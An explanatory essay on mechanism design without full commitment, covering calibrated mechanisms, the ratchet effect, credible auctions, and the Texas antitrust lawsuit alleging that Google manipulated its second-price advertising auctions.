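Agents who use a mechanism repeatedly can learn from their own outcomes, even when they don't see one another's moves. Many mechanisms, such as a platform's advertising auctions or a lender's scoring algorithm, keep the same rules for a long time, and these rules often depend on information that only the planner has. Doval and Smolin (2025), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, study how such learning limits the planner.

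In their example, a seller knows whether demand for her good is low or high, and the two are equally likely. A buyer knows only her own value, which is 1/2 or 1:

| | Chance that the buyer's value is 1/2 | Chance that it is 1 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| High demand | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/2 |

The buyer must agree to buy before she knows the price. If her value is 1/2, she thinks demand is high with probability 1/3, so she expects to pay 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2. If her value is 1, she thinks demand is high with probability 2/3, so she expects to pay 2/3 × 3/2 = 1. Either way she expects to break even and is willing to take part. The seller earns 3/4 on average, the entire surplus, because the price includes a side bet of the kind Cremer and McLean used.

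Now suppose the buyer can come back as often as she likes while demand stays the same. She learns the state from her first purchase. If the good was free, it will be free every time, and if she paid 3/2, which is more than it could ever be worth to her, she never returns. The seller therefore earns nothing after the first round in either state.

Doval and Smolin call a mechanism calibrated if agents would still take part and report honestly after learning everything that repeated use would teach them. An agent learns how his own reports affect his own outcome, including any lottery over outcomes, but not what the mechanism does to others. The more the mechanism's treatment of him depends on the planner's information, the more he learns, and the more separate incentive constraints the planner has to satisfy. To keep him from telling two states apart, she has to treat him the same way in both.

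Under private values, where the state doesn't affect what an outcome is worth to an agent, the planner can do no better than to announce the state and use the best mechanism for it. If she uses the same rules in two states, announcing which one holds does her no harm, because the agent's preferences are the same in both, and it lets her tailor the rules to each. In the example, the seller should charge 1/2 when demand is low, which earns 1/2, and 1 when demand is high, which earns 2/3. Her average is 7/12, or about 0.58. That is more than the 0.5 she would earn at the best single price, but she cannot extract the full surplus of 0.75.

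The result doesn't carry over to cases where the state changes what the good is worth. Suppose a good is worth 1 to type a and 0.4 to type b in one state, and the reverse in the other, with both types and both states equally likely and independent of each other. If the buyer knows the state, the seller's best price is 1, and she earns 0.5 on average. If the buyer doesn't know the state, both types expect the good to be worth 0.7, and the seller can charge 0.7 every time. The price is the same in both states, so the buyer learns nothing from it. The buyer must also be unable to infer the state from using the good. Doval and Smolin study a single buyer whose type is one number and who values money equally at every level of wealth. They find that full disclosure is optimal if the types always rank in the same order, but may not be if the state can reverse their order, as it does here.

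With one agent, every calibrated mechanism is equivalent to a two-step procedure in which the planner first tells the agent something about the state and then applies a rule that depends only on his report. With several agents, she can privately tell each of them something different, but the rules they face must be consistent with one another.

Doval and Smolin prove that calibration characterizes exactly what a planner can implement when an infinitely patient agent, whose type is redrawn at random each time, uses the same mechanism repeatedly. Such an agent gives no weight to what he pays while he is still learning. A buyer who makes only one purchase learns the state too late to use it, so the scheme with prices of 0 and 3/2 still works on her.

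A planner could also let the rules depend on an agent's past reports. She could then catch a buyer who claimed the low value far more often than the known odds suggest, but not one whose lies kept the reported frequencies in line with those odds. Tracking past reports lets her implement more decision rules when she can't use transfers, but not when she can.

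## When the planner can change course after learning agents' types

So far the planner has always done what she announced, even when the agents' reports made her regret it. Under f, she regrets it at (A1, B2), where she promised y although both agents prefer x.

Suppose the planner isn't bound by any rule, wants the largest total payoff, and questions Bob and then Ann. If Ann is A1, the planner chooses x, which everybody likes best and which gives a total of 4. If Ann is A2, z gives a total of 9 with B1 and 1 with B2, while y gives 5 with either. The planner then chooses z if she thinks Bob is more likely to be B1, and y if she thinks he is more likely to be B2. But both of Bob's types prefer y to z. If one report made y more likely than the other report did, both types would give it, so in equilibrium the planner learns nothing from Bob's report. She still considers his two types equally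 likely, so y and z both average 5 when Ann is A2. The total payoff averages (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5, compared with 5 under f, so the planner loses half a unit because she can't commit in advance.

The planner never wants to revise the efficient rule, under which Ann pays Bob one unit whenever the outcome is z, because it already picks the outcome with the largest total at every profile.

### A seller who rents twice

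A seller offers to rent a machine to a buyer in each of two periods. The buyer values it at 2 per period with probability 0.6 and at 1 with probability 0.4. His value is the same in both periods, and neither side discounts the second period. If the seller can commit to both prices in advance, she charges 2 each time and earns 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average. Charging 1 each time would earn 2.

Now suppose she can commit only to the current period's price. In the second period she will charge 2 if she thinks the buyer is more likely to have the high value, and 1 if she thinks the low value is more likely. At any first price above 1, only a high buyer would rent, so renting reveals his type and he pays 2 later. If the seller expected every high buyer to rent, she would take a refusal as a sign of the low value and charge 1 next time. At a first price of 1.50, for example, a high buyer would then gain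 0.50 by renting and 1 by refusing. High buyers therefore can't all rent at a first price above 1.

Some high buyers might rent at a first price of 2, since they gain nothing either way as long as the seller also charges 2 after a refusal. She will do that only if at least half of those who refuse are high buyers, so at most a third of the high buyers can rent in the first period. She then earns 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 in the first period and 1.2 later, a total of 1.6. She earns less with a first price between 1 and 2.

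At a first price of 1, everybody rents. The seller learns nothing, charges 2 in the second period, and earns 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. A high buyer has no reason to wait, since he gains 1 by renting now and could gain at most 1 by waiting. A first price below 1 only reduces revenue, so 2.2 is the most the seller can earn with posted prices.

No other first-period mechanism does better. With a hundred such buyers, sixty of them high, a seller who can commit earns 240. Renting to the forty low buyers in either period brings in 40 but costs her 60, because she must leave each high buyer 1 more in surplus to keep him from posing as low. To avoid that net loss of 20, she would have to turn the low buyers away in both periods. But if only low buyers went without a machine in the first period, she would know who they were and would rent to them at 1 in the second. She could avoid identifying them by also turning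 away forty high buyers in the first period, but that would cost her 80, so she accepts the loss of 20.

The balance changes when high buyers are more common. With eighty high buyers and twenty low ones, a seller who can commit earns 320. Without commitment, she would lose a net 60 by renting to the low buyers for one period, but only 40 if twenty high buyers go without in the first period and so can't be told apart from the low buyers. She therefore charges 2 in the first period, and in equilibrium each high buyer rents with probability 3/4. Since the buyers who don't rent are twenty high and twenty low, she is willing to charge them 2 again in the second period. She earns 280, or 2.8 per buyer, compared with 2.6 per buyer if she charged 1 in the first period.

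Economists call the buyer's reluctance to reveal his type the ratchet effect, because whatever he concedes today becomes the starting point tomorrow. A seller of a durable good can do much worse than this one, and under some conditions she loses nearly all her monopoly profit because buyers know she will be unable to resist cutting the price later, so they wait.

### Hiding the report from the planner

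The revelation principle fails for the seller who earns 2.8. In its proof, the planner plays the original game on the agent's behalf. Here the seller would ask the buyer for his value and, if he said it was high, rent to him at 2 with probability 3/4. But she could then use his report to set the second-period price. After an honest report of the low value she would charge 1, so a high buyer would claim to be low and gain 1. If the buyer reports honestly and the seller sees the report, she can earn at most 2.6. In the original game she learned less, because some high buyers behaved like low ones.

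Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, trace the problem to work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole in the late 1980s. Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz gave the first general analysis in 2001, assuming that the planner can work out the agent's message from what the mechanism shows her. They found that the agent's messages can still be reports of his type, but that the planner may do better if the agent sometimes lies. In 2007 they allowed the mechanism to hide the message and recovered truthful reporting in a one-period model, though they did not work out what the mechanism should show the planner instead.

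Doval and Skreta's answer is that it should show her a belief. The agent reports his type privately to a device. The device picks the current outcome and announces a probability distribution over the agent's types, and the planner sees only the outcome and the distribution. For the seller with a high buyer 80% of the time, the device works as follows:

| Buyer's report | Chance, given the report | Outcome in the first period | Probability of the high value that the device announces |
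|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3/4 | rents at 2 | 1 |
| High | 1/4 | no rental | 1/2 |
| Low | 1 | no rental | 1/2 |

The buyer now reports his type honestly. A high buyer gains nothing from either report, and a low buyer who claimed to be high would probably have to pay 2 for something worth 1 to him. The announced beliefs are also correct. The probability that the buyer is high and the device announces 1/2 is 0.2, and the probability that he is low and it announces 1/2 is also 0.2, so the two types are equally likely after that announcement. The seller earns 2.8 as before, but the device now randomises, whereas the buyer had to do so when she posted a price.

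Doval and Skreta prove that this always works for one agent whose type doesn't change, over any number of periods. For any equilibrium of the game in which the planner may choose any mechanism in each period, mechanisms that announce beliefs can produce the same joint distribution of types and outcomes, with an agent who always takes part and tells the truth. A theorist can then search for the best mechanism subject to constraints. The agent must be willing to take part and to be honest. The announced beliefs must average to the prior, as they do here (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8). Whatever the planner does next must be her best choice given the belief she has just received.

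The device could recommend what the planner should do in later periods if there is a last period from which to reason backwards. With an infinite horizon, each recommendation would have to refer to later mechanisms, which are themselves defined by their recommendations. Using beliefs instead of recommendations avoids this circularity.

The method overturned at least one accepted result. In 2006 Skreta found that a seller with one durable good and two periods to sell it does best by posting prices, but she limited the seller to the kind of mechanism that Bester and Strausz studied in 2001. With belief-announcing mechanisms, the seller can sometimes earn more by rationing, so that some buyers willing to pay the first-period price don't get the good. Some high-value buyers then remain in the second period, which gives the seller less reason to cut the price. The theorem also extends to types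 that change over time, if the next type depends only on the current type and outcome.

The planner therefore has a reason besides contextual privacy to limit what she learns. She can't act later on information she doesn't have, including in ways that would discourage agents from reporting honestly now. But she needs a device that she can't look inside, so the result still depends on commitment within each period.

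### A planner who can redesign without limit

*Mechanism design without commitment* (Vartiainen 2013, a draft marked preliminary) studies a planner who can replace the mechanism freely and as often as she likes. Theorists usually look for a mechanism that nobody would want to replace once the reports are in, but sometimes none exists. For example, when a seller and a buyer both have private information, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that every workable mechanism sometimes ends without a trade that would have benefited both, and the two would then rather start again.

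Vartiainen thinks this test is too strict, because the replacement might itself be replaced. He counts an alternative as a threat only if it would survive threats from other alternatives that meet the same condition. He splits a mechanism into two parts. The first turns the agents' reports into a public signal, and the planner can't tamper with it. The second assigns an outcome to each signal, but after seeing the signal the planner may discard that outcome and design a new mechanism. Her strategy must specify what she would do after every possible sequence of beliefs. It must always pick the mechanism she likes best among those she could carry out, and its current choice must be consistent with its later ones.

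He proves that such a strategy always exists if each agent has finitely many types and any two types of the same agent rank some pair of outcomes differently. The planner's choice may have to depend on how she arrived at her current beliefs as well as on the beliefs themselves.

For the seller and buyer, the planner can implement the best mechanism available with commitment, including its missed trades, even without commitment, but must choose carefully what the public signal reveals when there is no trade. In Vartiainen's construction, the signal leaves the traders thinking that both valuations may be high, that both may be low, or that the buyer's may be high and the seller's low.

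Myerson's numbers, with a cost of 0 or 4 and a value of 1 or 5, give an idea of why this stops the bargaining. Suppose the signal leaves only the three cases in which trade is worthwhile, with a gain of 5 when the cost is 0 and the value is 5, and a gain of 1 in the other two. Suppose too that a seller with cost 0 and a buyer with value 5 each think they are facing the other with probability a. If the traders planned to trade in all three cases, each of these two types could gain at least 4a by lying, just as in the original sale. Together they need at least 8a from honesty, but the most they can expect between them is

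5a + 2(1 − a),

so the plan fails if a is above 0.4. To trade in the case with the large gain, they would have to walk away from some of the trades with small gains, and they can't promise to do that. Knowing this, they don't reopen the talks.

### Cheating that no agent can detect

A planner who can't openly change the rules may still be able to break them in secret, but under f this doesn't help her. Suppose she again wants the largest total payoff, and at (A1, B2) she chooses x instead of y. Ann wouldn't notice, because f would have given x if Bob were B1. But Bob would notice, because f gives y when he reports B2, whatever Ann reports. Since (A1, B2) is the only profile at which the planner would rather depart from f, she keeps to f and the average total is 5 again.

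Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, build a theory on this idea. An auctioneer telephones the bidders one at a time, asks questions, and then announces the result. Each bidder hears only his own calls and sees only part of the outcome, such as whether he won and what he paid. A departure from the rules is safe if each bidder's experience always has an innocent explanation. This means that for every type profile θ and every bidder i, there are types θ′−i for the others such that an auctioneer who followed the rules at (θi, θ′−i) would have given bidder i the same experience. Equivalently, no bidder's consistent set is ever empty. A mechanism is credible if the auctioneer prefers following the rules to every safe departure.

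In a sealed second-price auction with bids of 10 and 6, the winner should pay 6. But the seller can tell him that the other bid was 9.99 and charge him that. He can't object, because a rival might have bid 9.99. The loser can't object either, because he knows only that somebody bid more than 6. The two explanations contradict each other, but nobody finds out unless the bidders talk to each other.

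Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer from Connecticut who ran second-price auctions by mail and admitted to charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot. They also note that Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out bids that nobody has made.

Bidders who expect this will treat the auction as one in which the winner pays about what he bid, so they will bid less than their values. Truthful bidding is then no longer a dominant strategy in practice. In a first-price auction the seller cannot overcharge the winner in this way, because he knows his own bid and therefore the price. She could secretly sell to the lower bidder, but she would earn less.

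In an ascending auction, the seller can cheat without being caught, but cheating lowers her expected revenue. Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the seller has set the reserve price that maximises her revenue, which is 5. If one bidder quits at 6, she could pretend that he is still bidding and carry on to 7, and the remaining bidder couldn't tell. But she knows only that the remaining bidder's value is between 6 and 10, whereas the seller with the sealed bids knew it was 10. The remaining bidder will stay until 7 with probability 3/4, and if he quits before then she sells nothing. Pretending earns 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 on average, while stopping earns 6 for certain.

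Without a reserve price, the seller would be tempted to break a promise to accept whatever price the bidding reached. If a rival quit at 2, for example, the seller would do better to keep raising the price to 5, which earns 5/8 × 5 = 3.125 on average.

### Sealed, strategy-proof or credible

Akbarpour and Li prove that no revenue-maximising auction can be sealed-bid, strategy-proof and credible at once. Among the auctions that maximise revenue, each pair of these properties singles out one familiar format, with a suitable reserve price:

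| Format | Sealed bids | Truth is a dominant strategy | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

The reason is that a bidder can have a dominant strategy only if the price he pays depends on the others' bids. If the seller already holds all the bids, she can misstate the ones that set the price. In their words, direct mechanisms "reveal too much, too soon". An ascending auction avoids this because the seller has to set the price before she knows how much the winner would have paid.

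The theorem assumes that the seller has one object and cares only about revenue, that only winners pay, and that bidders' values are private and drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution. The first-price auction is unique only in the limit, as the steps between possible values become very small. The most important assumption is that bidders communicate with the seller in private. If they all announced their bids publicly at the same moment, the second-price auction would be safe from cheating by the seller. Akbarpour and Li defend the privacy assumption by pointing out that bidders often want secrecy, sellers use it to make collusion harder, and online bidders don't know who the others are.

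They relax two of the other assumptions. If losers may also have to pay, the credible sealed formats are twin-bid auctions, in which each bid is paired with a lower amount that the bidder pays if he loses. The object goes to the bidder with the largest gap between the two amounts. Since this gap is what the seller gains by letting him win, she has no reason to choose anyone else. An auction in which everyone pays his bid, win or lose, is a special case. Under mild assumptions, twin-bid auctions are not strategy-proof, so a sealed format still cannot be both credible and strategy-proof. If bidders' values come from different distributions, the credible strategy-proof auction is an ascending one in which the price may rise faster for some bidders than for others.

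In 2020 the computer scientists Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg replied with a two-round auction. Bidders first commit to their bids cryptographically, so that they can't change them and the seller can't read them, and then reveal them. The seller can still invent bids, but she has to commit to them before she sees the real ones, and she loses a deposit if she later refuses to reveal one. For a common class of value distributions, the auction is strategy-proof, credible and revenue-maximising. Akbarpour and Li's theorem doesn't rule this out because the auction takes two rounds and uses cryptography, which their model of telephone calls doesn't allow for.

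Which property to give up depends on the sale. Some advertising auctions finish in milliseconds, so they can't have many rounds. A dominant strategy is most useful to inexperienced bidders. Credibility matters most when bidders don't know one another or insist on secrecy.

### An allegation about advertising auctions

Texas and more than a dozen other states accuse Google of both kinds of broken promise in a lawsuit they brought in 2020. In a January 2022 version of the complaint, quoted by Haupt and Hitzig, the states allege that Google encouraged advertisers to bid their true values in its second-price ad auctions, then secretly used each buyer's past bids to set a minimum price just for that buyer.

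If the seller set minimum prices from earlier bids, an advertiser who bid 10 yesterday might face a minimum of 9 today, much as a high-value renter who reveals his value pays more in the second period. The advertiser would also have trouble noticing, since a rival's bid could explain the high price. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in a single second-price auction, but not in a series of them where the seller uses bids this way.

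Google denies wrongdoing, and its *Trial Media Center* lists replies that call the Texas attorney general's claims misleading and false. No jury has yet decided whether the allegation is true. In June 2025, Judge Sean Jordan ruled that a dozen states could take antitrust claims to a jury and that 15 could do so with deceptive trade practice claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025).

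A month later he postponed the trial until a final judgment in a related case in Virginia, as Scarcella reported in *US judge delays Texas antitrust trial over Google digital ads*. The states were then seeking more than $100 billion in penalties. The Justice Department and another group of states had brought the Virginia case, in which Judge Leonie Brinkema had already found in April 2025 that Google illegally monopolised two advertising markets.

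In September 2026 Brinkema ordered Google to change how it runs its advertising business but did not break it up. She also declined to make Google publish the code behind its ad server's auctions, which would have let outsiders check some of the rules (Rijo 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). By October, Google's appeal in that case was under discussion in a New York court (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*). Nathan Johnson, who was elected Texas attorney general in November 2026, will soon take over the Texas case. He told the Texas Tribune that he would review all of his predecessor's lawsuits (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues 2026, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*).
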